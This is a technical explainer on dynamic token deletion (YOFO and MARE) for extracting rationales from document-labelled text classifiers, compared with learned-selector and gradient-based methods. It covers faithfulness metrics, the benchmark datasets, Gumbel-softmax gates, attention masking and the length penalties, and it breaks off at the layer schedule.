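# Dynamic token deletion for extracting rationales from document labels, compared with gradient-based and learned-selector methods

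## Rationales, document labels and how rationales are judged

Dynamic token deletion is a method for finding the words behind a text classifier's decision. Researchers train a neural network on texts with known labels, and the network drops words from each text as it processes it. The remaining words serve as the explanation, called a rationale. "Dynamic token deletion" is a description, not an established name. *You Only Forward Once* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, called YOFO. A rationale can be judged by whether the network relied on the remaining words or by whether a person would have chosen them. These criteria are easy to confuse, and a method can do well on one and poorly on the other.

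### Text classifiers and transformers

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed number of classes. For a hotel review, the classes might be "satisfied with the cleanliness" and "dissatisfied with the cleanliness". The classifier computes a probability for each class and predicts the most probable one.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. In the base size of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that much of this work builds on, an embedding has 768 numbers. The embeddings then go through a transformer encoder, which is a stack of layers, twelve in that model. A token's hidden state is its list of numbers after a given layer. Every layer takes in one hidden state per token and puts out one per token, so each token keeps its own slot throughout the stack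 and can be deleted partway through.

The layers mix information between slots by attention. For token i, the layer computes a score sᵢⱼ against every token j in the text, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

mixture for token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a transformed copy of token j's current hidden state, and both the transformation and the way the layer computes scores are learned during training. The layer adds the mixture to token i's old state and passes the result through a small network that processes each token separately. In "not very clean", the slot for "clean" might draw half its mixture from "not". After that layer the slot no longer represents only "clean", and a few layers later it may carry traces of the whole review. A large attention weight on that slot is therefore a weight on everything mixed into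 it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) suggest in *ERASER* that this blending is probably why attention weights make unreliable explanations.

BERT also puts a classification token, which doesn't represent a word, in front of the text. This token gathers information from the other tokens through attention, and a small final layer computes the class probabilities from its last hidden state. YOFO can delete any token except the classification token.

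### What counts as a rationale

Most later work starts from the definition in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). A rationale is a subset of the words in the text. It must be short and coherent, made up of phrases rather than scattered words, and it must be enough to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. *From outputs to insights* (Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2024) calls such rationales extractive and distinguishes them from abstractive rationales, which are free-text explanations that need not quote the input. Only extractive rationales are relevant to token deletion.

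A token mask represents an extractive rationale as a list with a one for every token kept and a zero for every token dropped. A text of l tokens has 2^l possible masks. A review of 150 tokens has more than 10^45, which is too many to try, so every method needs some way of searching.

Jiang and colleagues think the 2016 definition is too strict. In their version, a rationale should be enough to support the prediction, but the model need not make its prediction from the rationale. This difference affects whether the remaining words fully account for the prediction. A classifier that receives only the rationale can use nothing else to make its prediction, but if a classifier processes the full text in its lower layers and drops words later, those words may have already influenced the classification token.

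### Document labels and human marks

People can also supply rationales, a practice that goes back to 2007, when Omar Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the passages that justified a label. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) surveys the work that followed. Several of the studies it covers report that highlighting at most doubles the annotation time for tasks such as sentiment. A few projects ask annotators to highlight every word that bears on the label, while most ask for enough to justify it, and annotators often disagree about which words to highlight.

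A document label is much coarser. It gives one class for the whole text and marks no words. It often requires no extra annotation, because people who review hotels or beers already leave star ratings. The label "Cleanliness: negative" indicates that a review contains a complaint about dirt, but not where the complaint is.

Training an extractor on document labels alone is called both "unsupervised" and "weakly supervised". In papers on rationale extraction, "unsupervised" nearly always has this meaning. Lei and colleagues call their task "entirely unsupervised in the sense that we assume no explicit annotations" of the words to select, though their model trains on ratings. Mendez Guzman and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues use the term in the same way. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) use both names in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*. Their introduction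 describes ratings as "a form of weak supervision", but a page later they count training on ratings alone as "no supervision". DeYoung and colleagues say "instance-level supervision", which is clearer but not widely used. "Weak supervision" is the better description, because the labels provide a training signal that bears only indirectly on the choice of words.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

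A rationale is faithful to the extent that it picks out the words the model used, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people would mark as the reason. DeYoung and colleagues stress that agreement with people does not show that the model relied on those words.

A system can predict the correct label from a meaningless rationale, as a beer review in *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows. The reviewer disliked the smell and wrote "stale cereal grains dominate", and the label for aroma is negative. Liu and colleagues ran a standard two-network system on the review, in which one network selects words and a second classifies the selection. The first network selected only a hyphen, and the second correctly classified the aroma as negative. According to Liu and colleagues, a selector can happen to pick hyphens from negative reviews early in training, and the second network then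 learns to treat a hyphen as the sign of a bad smell.

The hyphen doesn't explain why the beer smells bad, but it shows exactly what the second network used, because that network had no other input. It doesn't show how the first network, which received the whole review, selected the hyphen. If a different classifier also depended on hyphens and an explanation tool highlighted "stale cereal grains dominate", that rationale would be plausible but false. This is probably the worse failure in practice, because a person who looks at the highlighted words will see nothing wrong.

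### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and token F1

ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, and its measures have become common currency. The texts run from sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens to reports of clinical trials averaging 4,761. Two of the measures concern faithfulness. Let x be the full text, r the rationale, and x∖r the text with the rationale cut out. Let p( ) be the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicted on the full text. Then:

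sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

Suppose a classifier labels a hotel review negative with probability 0.90. The probability is 0.85 when the classifier sees only the rationale, and 0.40 when it sees the review without the rationale. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Both are good results, because lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better. Despite its name, sufficiency measures the probability lost by keeping only the rationale.

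A rationale can do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. If the guest complains about dirt twice and the rationale contains one of the complaints, that complaint may be nearly enough by itself to support the prediction, but removing it changes little because the other complaint remains, so comprehensiveness is close to zero. Either score can also be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident when the rationale was removed.

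For methods that rank tokens by score without selecting any, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results. As a baseline, random scores on ERASER's film reviews produced a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. Both measures require running the classifier on text with tokens removed, which is unlike anything it was trained on, and DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness remains an open question.

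Plausibility needs human marks to compare against. The usual measure is token F1, which combines two fractions:

precision = tokens both extracted and human-marked / tokens extracted

recall = tokens both extracted and human-marked / tokens human-marked

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a method extracts 20 tokens, people marked 25, and 15 are in both sets, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and token F1 is about 0.67. Papers on rationale extraction usually multiply F1 by 100.

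Token F1 depends heavily on the share kept, the fraction of tokens left in the rationale. Where people marked 18.5 per cent of the text, a method that keeps 10 per cent can reach a recall of only 54 per cent even if every token it keeps is right, which caps its F1 at about 70. Scores from runs with different shares kept are therefore hard to compare. The F1 expected by chance also varies with how much people marked, since picking the same share of tokens at random gives about 18.5 where they marked 18.5 per cent and about 8.5 where they marked 8.5 per cent.

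For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues tried three ways of scoring words on the film reviews. The ranking of the three by agreement with human marks was the reverse of their ranking by comprehensiveness, so one measure cannot replace the other.

### The two standard test sets

Most results for weakly supervised methods come from beer and hotel reviews. Both collections have a separate rating for each aspect of the beer or hotel, so a method has to find the words about, say, smell in a text that also discusses colour and taste.

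McAuley and colleagues collected about 1.59 million beer reviews from the website BeerAdvocate and sought labels for the aspect each sentence covers. Crowd workers' answers matched McAuley's own in only about 30 per cent of cases, so the team hired two people who could answer simple questions about beer. These two independently labelled the same 1,000 reviews and agreed almost perfectly. The annotated test set that Lei and colleagues reused has 994 reviews. The annotators marked which sentences discuss an aspect but were not asked which words justified the rating. A method therefore gets full credit for keeping every word of a sentence about appearance, even if the sentence is uninformative.

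Lei and colleagues found an average correlation of 63.5 per cent between the ratings for different aspects, which is a defect for this purpose. A beer that looks good usually gets a good mark for smell, so a model can predict the appearance rating from the words about smell. To get around this, Lei and colleagues built a decorrelated training set for each aspect. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the aspect's rating from the other four ratings, and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They used appearance, aroma and palate, and left out taste because it was still too strongly correlated with the overall rating.

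*Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents* objects that such sets do not reflect real data, which is true.

The 2019 paper reports average correlations of 71.8 per cent in its beer reviews and 63.0 per cent in its hotel reviews, so a model in actual use would encounter correlated data. Jiang and colleagues test on both the correlated and decorrelated versions. The correlated version is the harder test of plausibility, and a low token F1 on it is ambiguous, because a model that predicts appearance from words about smell and extracts those words scores badly even though its rationale correctly shows the basis for its prediction.

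The hotel reviews come from TripAdvisor. For *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018), Bao, Chang and colleagues had five students mark rationales in 200 reviews, 100 positive and 100 negative, for each of three aspects (location, service and cleanliness). They intended the marks as training data, but later researchers used them as a test set. The students looked for rationales "short and coherent, yet sufficient for supporting the label", so a method loses precision when it finds a second, equally good complaint that the student did not mark.

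Most recent work reduces the ratings to two classes and discards the middle. On the beer scale of 0 to 1, ratings of 0.4 or less become negative and ratings of 0.6 or more positive, which also removes some of the 994 annotated reviews. Liu and colleagues give these counts for what remains:

| Aspect | Annotated reviews | Positive | Negative | Share of text marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 936 | 923 | 13 | 18.5% |
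| Beer, aroma | 877 | 848 | 29 | 15.6% |
| Beer, palate | 805 | 785 | 20 | 12.4% |
| Hotel, location | 200 | 104 | 96 | 8.5% |
| Hotel, service | 200 | 101 | 99 | 11.5% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 200 | 99 | 101 | 8.9% |

The beer set has only 13 negative reviews for appearance, so its figures barely measure performance on negative reviews. The hotel set is balanced but small. Researchers also do not always match the share of text kept to the share that humans marked. For hotel reviews, *SPECTRA* (2021) sets the share kept at 15 per cent, while human marks average around 10 per cent.

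### Three families of methods

Dynamic token deletion uses a single transformer to predict the label and extract the rationale. Small networks in its layers, called deletion gates, keep or delete each token. The model predicts the label from the classification token, which is always kept, and the other tokens left at the end are the rationale.

Learned selectors, such as the system that picked the hyphen, use two networks. The selector produces a token mask from the full text, and the predictor classifies using only the tokens the mask keeps. DeYoung and colleagues regard such rationales as faithful by construction and report only how well they agree with human annotations.

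The remaining family of methods starts from a trained classifier and leaves it unchanged. Gradient-based methods compute how strongly the predicted class's probability responds to small changes in each token's embedding. Other methods erase or alter words and record how the prediction changes. Both approaches give each token an attribution score, and the rationale consists of the highest-scoring tokens, up to a cut-off the researcher chooses.

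## How deletion gates remove tokens layer by layer

Researchers first deleted tokens inside transformers to make the models faster. Each layer's attention compares every token with every other token, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. When a classifier predicts from the classification token alone, the other tokens' hidden states also matter little in the last layers. YOFO took most of its methods from this work, which helps explain some of its oddities.

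### Token reduction before YOFO

*PoWER-BERT* (2020), by Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues at IBM Research India, introduced one of the first such methods. They compared the hidden states of all the tokens in a text and found that they grow more alike from layer to layer, an effect they call "diffusion of information". By the last layer, the token positions are nearly interchangeable. On sentences from film reviews, predicting from another position instead of the classification token's lowered accuracy by only about 1.2 points on average, from a baseline of 92.4 per cent.

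PoWER-BERT therefore drops some tokens at every layer. It ranks them by how much attention they get:

score of token j = Σₕ Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

The inner sum runs over all tokens i, and the outer sum runs over the layer's attention heads, which are parallel attention calculations with separate learned transformations. Each layer then keeps a set number of the highest-scoring tokens. For one dataset with inputs of 256 tokens, the model kept 153 after the first layer, 125 after the second and 5 after the twelfth. This cut the number of hidden states to process from 3,072 to 868. Across their datasets, Goyal and colleagues made BERT 2 to 4.5 times faster and lost at most about one point of accuracy.

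A static strategy keeps the same token positions in every text, while a dynamic one chooses them separately for each text. With equal numbers of tokens kept, the dynamic strategy reached 88.3 per cent accuracy on the film sentences, compared with 85.7 per cent for keeping random positions and 85.4 per cent for keeping the opening positions.

Two methods from 2021 changed how the model chooses which tokens to delete. Learned Token Pruning still scores tokens by attention but learns the cut-off. TR-BERT uses a separate network to choose tokens based on their hidden states. *Transkimmer* (Guan et al., 2022) also uses hidden states, but it puts a small network before every layer and trains these networks together with the classifier. YOFO uses Transkimmer's networks as its deletion gates.

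A deletion method built for speed need not leave a readable explanation. In examples from Goyal and colleagues, the first layer removes punctuation and common words, and later layers remove words that look important. This doesn't harm the prediction, because other token positions have already absorbed the information. In a film-review example from Guan and colleagues, only the classification token goes through all the layers, which is excellent for speed but leaves no words as a rationale. Transkimmer can also split a word, as when it dropped the two pieces of "Francia" at layers 4 and 6.

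*AdapLeR* (Modarressi, Mohebbi and Pilehvar, 2022) connected token reduction with human rationales before YOFO did. Modarressi and colleagues trained BERT on only the words that people had marked in ERASER's film reviews, and its accuracy rose from 93.3 to 96.7 per cent. The marked words were thus an almost ideal set to keep, at least for film reviews. In AdapLeR, a small network at each layer estimates every token's gradient-based attribution score, since computing the real gradients would slow the model down. The model drops tokens whose estimated scores fall below a learned threshold. The tokens it kept included fewer unmarked words than selections based on attention or on the real gradient scores did. But the aim was speed, and Modarressi and colleagues call the rationales a by-product.

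Jiang and colleagues reversed these priorities in YOFO, which deletes tokens only after the model has had time to gather information from them and keeps some unimportant words so that people can read the result.

### One pass through YOFO

Every layer of YOFO has its own gate. Write Hᵢ₋₁ for the hidden states that enter layer i, and gᵢ for that layer's gate. The gate produces a fresh mask, which the model multiplies, token by token, by the mask from the layer before:

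m̃ᵢ = gᵢ(Hᵢ₋₁)

mᵢ = m̃ᵢ × mᵢ₋₁

The starting mask m₀ is all ones. The gate is a two-layer network that turns a token's hidden state into two probabilities, one for keeping the token and one for dropping it. In Transkimmer, the gates add only about 7.9 per cent to the model's parameters and 6.5 per cent to its computation.

A gate of this kind processes each token separately, based on that token's hidden state, so it can use context only to the extent that attention has already mixed it into that state. At the first layer, the gate's input for "clean" is just an embedding, so the gate cannot distinguish "very clean" from "not clean".

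Suppose a toy version with three layers classifies the cleanliness of a hotel from the review "nice staff, filthy sheets":

| | nice | staff | , | filthy | sheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mask after gate 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mask after gate 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mask after gate 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

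Gate 2 outputs a one for the comma, but the comma stays deleted because its mask value is already zero, and zero times one is zero. The same happens to "nice" at gate 3. No deleted token can return, so the text can only get shorter. The rationale consists of the tokens that the final mask keeps, here "filthy sheets".

The multiplication makes the gates stricter together than any of them is alone. If twelve gates each independently kept a token with probability 0.95, the token would survive all twelve only 54 per cent of the time. A token deleted by mistake also can't be recovered in later layers. The default version of YOFO is trained to keep the whole text through the first nine of its twelve layers.

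The classification token's entry in the mask is always one, so the model can still predict the class from it after the last layer. One pass therefore yields both the prediction and the rationale, hence the name. (The unrelated *You Only Forward Once: An Efficient Compositional Judging Paradigm* (2025) uses the same name for a way of having a language model check a list of requirements. It deletes nothing.)

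### Why a hard choice needs Gumbel-softmax

A gate has to output exactly zero or one, which makes it difficult to train. Training a neural network involves computing gradients, which measure how the error would change if each adjustable number in the network changed slightly. Each number is then moved in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a gate gives a token a 0.70 probability of being worth keeping, and keeps every token above 0.5. Raising the probability to 0.71 leaves the output at one, so the error stays the same, the gradient is zero, and the gate never improves.

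Earlier methods got around this with more elaborate training. PoWER-BERT and Learned Token Pruning multiply hidden states by fractions for part of their training, which lets gradients through, and finish with a round of training under hard cuts. Guan and colleagues' objection that such models lose accuracy because they make hard cuts only after training therefore seems unfair. TR-BERT uses reinforcement learning, which tries out deletions and makes the ones that work more likely. According to Modarressi and colleagues, TR-BERT removes tokens at only two layers because there are so many possible deletions to try.

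Transkimmer, and YOFO after it, use Gumbel-softmax, a technique that Eric Jang, Shixiang Gu and Ben Poole published in 2017. Let π be the gate's two probabilities, one for keep and one for drop. The technique adds a random number g to the logarithm of each and puts the results through a softmax, the same operation that turns attention scores into weights:

yₖ = exp((log πₖ + gₖ) / τ) / Σₗ exp((log πₗ + gₗ) / τ)

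Here k stands for keep or drop, and the sum in the denominator covers both. The random numbers g come from the Gumbel distribution, which one can sample by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u). With this distribution, each option has the larger total, log π + g, with exactly probability π, so a token with a keep probability of 0.7 stays in 70 per cent of draws. All the randomness comes from g, which does not depend on the network's parameters. The gate's probabilities enter the formula through differentiable operations, so a gradient can reach them.

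The temperature τ controls how close the result comes to zero or one. Suppose the keep probability is 0.7 and the draws are 0.2 for keep and 0.5 for drop. The totals are then −0.157 for keep and −0.704 for drop, so the token is kept. At a temperature of 1, y for keep is only 0.63, but at 0.1, the value Guan and colleagues use throughout, it is 0.996. If the draws are instead −0.3 for keep and 1.1 for drop, drop has the larger total, and y for keep is 0.004 at a temperature of 0.1.

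That value still isn't exactly zero or one, so the last step is to round it. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026), which applies the technique to a learned selector, describes this step. The model uses the rounded value in the forward pass but computes gradients as if the rounding had not happened, using the slope of the smooth value. The resulting gradient is an estimate because it comes from a function slightly different from the one the model computed.

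A low temperature brings the two functions closer together, but it also makes the gradient small when the totals are far apart. In the example with 0.996, the slope of y with respect to the gap between the totals is about 0.04, compared with 2.5 at an exact tie. A gate trained this way learns mostly from cases where the totals are nearly equal. The random draws are useful partly because they keep producing such cases and occasionally let the less likely option win.

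Untrained gates would delete much of the text at random before the classifier had learned to handle the deletions. Guan and colleagues prevent this by starting every gate with a strong bias towards keeping tokens, which gives a typical token a keep probability above 0.9999. The gates then learn to delete tokens gradually during training.

### Masking attention instead of zeroing hidden states

When a token's gate is zero, the model has to remove that token. In YOFO, Jiang and colleagues first tried multiplying the token's hidden state by zero, but they report "extremely poor performance" in training. They believe the zeros disrupt the flow of gradients through the hidden states, but do not report testing this.

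Setting a token's hidden state to zero is likely to cause another problem, because the token still receives attention. Its attention score is zero, apart from a constant that every token shares, but attention weights are proportional to exp(score), and exp(0) is 1. If the other two tokens in a three-token text have scores of 1 and 2, the zeroed token still gets 9 per cent of the weight, while contributing almost nothing to the other tokens' representations.

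Taking the slot out altogether would avoid that, and it is what Transkimmer does once training is over. During training it doesn't work well, because no gradient comes back from a slot that no longer exists, and the gate gets no signal about the tokens it dropped. Guan and colleagues found that this interferes with learning. Their solution, which YOFO adopted, is to leave every token in place and set the attention weights on the dropped ones to zero:

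ãᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ × mⱼ

The other tokens can then draw nothing from token j, and a gradient still reaches the gate through mⱼ.

Multiplying by the mask before the softmax would not delete a token, because a score of zero still gives it a weight proportional to exp(0). Jiang and colleagues write in the YOFO paper that they multiply the mask by the "attention scores", but they don't say whether this happens before or after the softmax. The same four researchers later built a version for several aspects at once, *MARE* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2024), and its printed code multiplies after the softmax. Guan and colleagues also describe zeroing the weights, so YOFO almost certainly multiplies after the softmax too.

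The printed code doesn't rescale the remaining weights. Suppose the classification token's weights on itself, "room" and "filthy" are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the gate drops "room". The weights become 0.5, 0 and 0.3, which sum to 0.8. If "room" were actually deleted, the softmax would run over only the other two tokens and give 0.625 and 0.375. Guan and colleagues write that masking gives the remaining tokens the same values as actual pruning, but their equation has no rescaling step either, and without one the values differ. A model trained with masks and then run with real deletion, as Transkimmer is, gives the remaining tokens somewhat larger weights in use than in training.

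The missing step also lets a dropped token keep some influence, because its score still counts in the softmax denominator. The weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 could come from exponentiated scores of 5, 2 and 3. If the exponentiated score for "room" were 10 instead of 2, the classification token's remaining weights would be 0.28 and 0.17 instead of 0.5 and 0.3. None of the content of "room" gets through, but its score changes the classification token's attention weight on "filthy".

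*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* describes multiplying the attention weights by a mask, then rescaling them to add up to one. AdapLeR instead adds a number to each token's score before the softmax, which then rescales the weights. Adding zero keeps the token fully, while adding a very large negative number removes it. AdapLeR makes this penalty steeper after each round of training, so that it removes tokens gradually.

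### Incomplete deletion and hard deletion

YOFO's masking stops other tokens from drawing on a dropped token, but it does nothing to stop the dropped token from drawing on them. In the MARE paper, Jiang and colleagues call this "incomplete deletion". The full three-token example shows it. The mask is (1, 0, 1), and each cell lists the weights on the classification token, "room" and "filthy", in that order:

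| Slot to update | Original weights | Attention masking | Hard deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5, 0, 0.3 | 0.5, 0, 0.3 |
| "room" | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| "filthy" | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2, 0, 0.5 | 0.2, 0, 0.5 |

Under attention masking, the model applies the same mask to every row, so only the column for "room" goes to zero. The row for "room" still has a weight of 0.3 on each of the two tokens the gate kept, so its position holds a blend of them.

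Hard deletion, MARE's remedy, clears the row as well. It replaces the list of ones and zeros with a grid, the outer product of the mask with itself, in which the entry for tokens i and j is mᵢ × mⱼ. An entry is one only if both tokens survive:

| | Classification token | room | filthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classification token** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **room** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **filthy** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

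Multiplying the attention weights by this grid gives the last column of the earlier table. Jiang and colleagues say that all-zero vectors then represent the deleted tokens. This is true of the attention mixture, but a standard BERT layer adds that mixture to the token's old hidden state. Hard deletion therefore stops "room" from exchanging information with other tokens without erasing its old hidden state.

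For a model with a single aspect, the two methods should differ little. YOFO's running mask prevents surviving tokens from drawing content from the slot for "room" again, whatever that slot contains. With rescaled weights, the two methods would give exactly the same prediction. Without rescaling, the slot's content affects its score, which can still slightly shift the weights on other tokens through the softmax denominator. Incomplete deletion becomes a serious problem when a model has to keep several rationales separate in the same pass.

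### Several aspects in one pass

A YOFO model handles one aspect, so explaining location, service and cleanliness takes three models and three passes. MARE handles all three at once by putting one classification token per aspect in front of the text and giving each aspect its own token mask.

Its gates also work differently. A YOFO gate turns one hidden state into a choice, with nothing to compare it to. A MARE gate compares each word with the classification token of the aspect in question. It transforms the classification token's hidden state into a vector q and the word's hidden state into a vector k, with separate learned transformations for each aspect, and computes

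score = q · k / √d

where d is the length of the vectors. Gumbel-softmax and rounding then turn the scores into zeros and ones. The published formula is hard to take literally at this point. It applies the softmax across the words of the text, which would make them compete for a total of one, yet Jiang and colleagues also say that the mask starts out as nearly all ones. The model presumably makes a separate keep-or-drop choice for each word, as YOFO does.

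In their example, a review contains "good place" and "bad service". The mask for location keeps the first phrase and the mask for service keeps the second. MARE computes the outer product for each aspect, adds the results and changes anything above one to one. With C1 as the classification token for location and C2 for service, the grid is:

| | C1 | C2 | good | place | bad | service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
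| **C1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **C2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **good** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **place** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **bad** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **service** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

C1 can draw on "good" and "place" and on nothing that belongs to service. The model classifies location from C1 and service from C2.

Attention masking cannot produce this pattern. It has only a single list of ones and zeros for the whole text, so with two aspects it must keep every word that either aspect needs. C1 would then draw on "bad" as freely as on "good". Jiang and colleagues ran MARE both ways on the beer reviews:

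| | Token F1, attention masking | Token F1, hard deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 69.4 | 92.5 |
| Aroma | 68.6 | 92.0 |
| Palate | 3.9 | 82.0 |

Attention masking also reduced accuracy on held-out reviews, by 3.5 to 6.3 points. The results clearly favor hard deletion for a model with several aspects, and the score of 3.9 suggests that the palate rationales collapsed altogether. The experiment does not show whether YOFO, which has a single aspect, would benefit from the change.

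The separation is limited because MARE, sensibly, allows one word to belong to several aspects. In "lovely location and staff", for example, "lovely" describes both. It can draw on "location" and "staff" in one layer, and C1 can draw on "lovely" in the next, so information about the staff can reach the location prediction in two steps. The grid keeps aspects fully apart only when their rationales don't overlap. It also applies only once deletion begins, and in both MARE and YOFO all the tokens mix freely for nine layers before that.

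The starting values of the extra classification tokens affect how well MARE identifies rationales. MARE gives each aspect its own copy of BERT's original classification token, and each copy then changes separately during training. Token F1 on the appearance aspect fell from 92.5 to 87.1 when all but one of the tokens started from random values, and to 85.1 when every aspect shared one token embedding. Jiang and colleagues found that the shared version could not learn that different aspects need different amounts of text.

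In use, MARE has no fixed quota of words, so its gates can keep nothing for an aspect that the review never mentions. One hotel review praises "top - notch service and staff" and has a marked rationale only for service. MARE extracted words for service and none for location or cleanliness. In another review, where the annotators had marked only the words about location, it also extracted comments about pleasant staff and spotless bathrooms. A YOFO model trained to keep about a tenth of every text is less flexible, because its training pushes it toward that share whether or not the review discusses the aspect.

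### Related methods since MARE

No paper seems to have used the name "dynamic token deletion" for such a method, and YOFO and MARE don't appear to have had a direct successor in 2025 or 2026. The closest later relative is *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025). Like YOFO and MARE, it uses one model and one forward pass, but it deletes no tokens. The model learns to classify the full text and, in the same pass, gives every token an importance score for each class. Training uses the model's own outputs to teach it which spans to score highly. This avoids gates, masks and the problems of blank slots, but the classifier can still use words outside the rationale at every layer.

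Jiang and colleagues also state that MARE works only with encoders such as BERT, and not yet with the decoder-only models behind most chatbots. In a decoder-only model, each token receives information only from the tokens before it, so a classification token at the front of the text would receive no information from the text.

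## Training the gates from document labels

YOFO's gates can learn from document labels because deleting a word that the classifier needs makes its prediction worse. A separate penalty forces the model to delete most of the text, so it tends to start with the words that matter least to the prediction. The training objective does not use words that people have marked.

### How a label affects individual words

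The label enters through cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers:

label loss = −log p(correct class)

Suppose the model correctly gives the review "nice staff, filthy sheets" a 0.90 probability of being negative about cleanliness, so the label loss is 0.11. If deleting "staff" leaves the probability at 0.90, the loss doesn't change. If deleting "filthy" lowers the probability to 0.50, the loss rises to 0.69.

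The mask multiplies the attention weights, so a single gradient computation estimates how the loss would change if the model attended slightly less to each token. This avoids having to delete the tokens one by one. Training then makes the gates more likely to keep tokens whose removal would raise the loss.

Each gate applies the same parameters to every token of every review, so the gates learn from word patterns across the whole training set. They would learn very little from one review, where "sheets" might be as good a clue as "filthy". But the hotel cleanliness training set has 75,049 positive and 75,049 negative reviews. "Sheets" appears in both kinds and "filthy" almost only in negative ones, so the classifier comes to depend on "filthy" and the gates learn to keep it. The gates will also keep a word that merely tends to accompany the label. For example, keeping "refund" lowers the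 label loss if guests who complain about dirt often mention a refund.

The label loss alone does little to make the gates delete tokens, because the full text is usually at least as informative as part of it. As *SPECTRA* points out, an extractor that returned the whole text would explain nothing, so every method needs something that favours shorter extracts. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) trains a learned selector with a label loss and a length term when there are no human marks, and replaces the length term with a loss based on the marks when there are. YOFO has the length term but no loss based on human marks.

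### The length and contiguity penalties

YOFO's full loss has three parts:

total loss = label loss + β × length penalty + γ × contiguity penalty

The weights β and γ set the strength of the two penalties. For a text of l tokens and a model of N layers, let mᵢⱼ be the mask value of token j after gate i, and let tᵢ be the target share for that layer. Then:

length penalty = (1/N) Σᵢ | (1/l) Σⱼ mᵢⱼ − tᵢ |

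contiguity penalty = Σᵢ Σⱼ | mᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − mᵢⱼ | / (N(l − 1))

The length penalty is the average gap between the share of tokens kept and its target. The contiguity penalty is the fraction of neighbouring pairs whose mask values differ. Jiang and colleagues added the contiguity penalty because YOFO otherwise produced fragments that were hard to read.

For one layer, ten tokens and a target of 0.2, two possible masks compare as follows:

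| Mask | Share kept | Length penalty | Changes | Contiguity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0011100100 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 of 9 | 0.44 |
| 0011000000 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 of 9 | 0.22 |

With both weights set to 3, the penalties add 1.93 to the loss for the first mask and 0.67 for the second. The second, shorter mask therefore has the lower total loss unless it raises the label loss by more than 1.27. If the correct class has a probability of 0.95 with the first mask, that probability can drop to about 0.27 with the second and the second will still have the lower total loss.

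The pressure is weaker in a full model because the penalties are averaged over all layers. If these masks applied only in the last three of twelve layers, and the first nine kept everything as their targets require, the difference would shrink to 0.32. Training would then favor the shorter mask only if the probability stayed above about 0.69. Jiang and colleagues tried eight values for the penalty weights, from 0.3 to 15.

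The contiguity penalty also explains why some unimportant words survive. The mask 0011011000 has four changes among its nine neighbouring pairs. Filling the one-token gap raises the share kept by 0.1 but removes two of the four changes, which lowers the contiguity penalty by 2/9 (about 0.22). With equal weights, as in MARE, filling a one-token gap always reduces the combined penalty. A rationale is therefore more likely to contain "filthy and smelly" than the two adjectives alone, even if "and" does not affect the prediction.

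Transkimmer, the source of YOFO's gates, uses a simpler length penalty with no target. Guan and colleagues add the average share of tokens kept to the loss, with a weight between 0.1 and 0.8 depending on the dataset. Each further deletion lowers this penalty, which makes sense when the aim is speed. YOFO's penalty rises again once the share falls below the target, so training encourages the model to keep some words for the reader.

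Learned selectors were already commonly trained with a penalty on the gap from a target share. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used this penalty to control the share more precisely than Lei and colleagues' original penalty had. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) still uses essentially the same two penalties. YOFO extends them to every layer, which requires a target for each layer.

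### The layer schedule

YOFO's schedule divides the transformer's layers into three groups. The early layers keep the whole text, so that tokens can exchange information before the gates start deleting them. The middle layers delete tokens until the share kept reaches its final value. The late layers keep that share constant and refine the prediction from the remaining tokens, although the classification token also retains information it gathered in earlier layers.

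Three settings define the schedule:

- k is the number of layers that keep everything.
- d is the number of layers over which the share falls.
- s is the final share.

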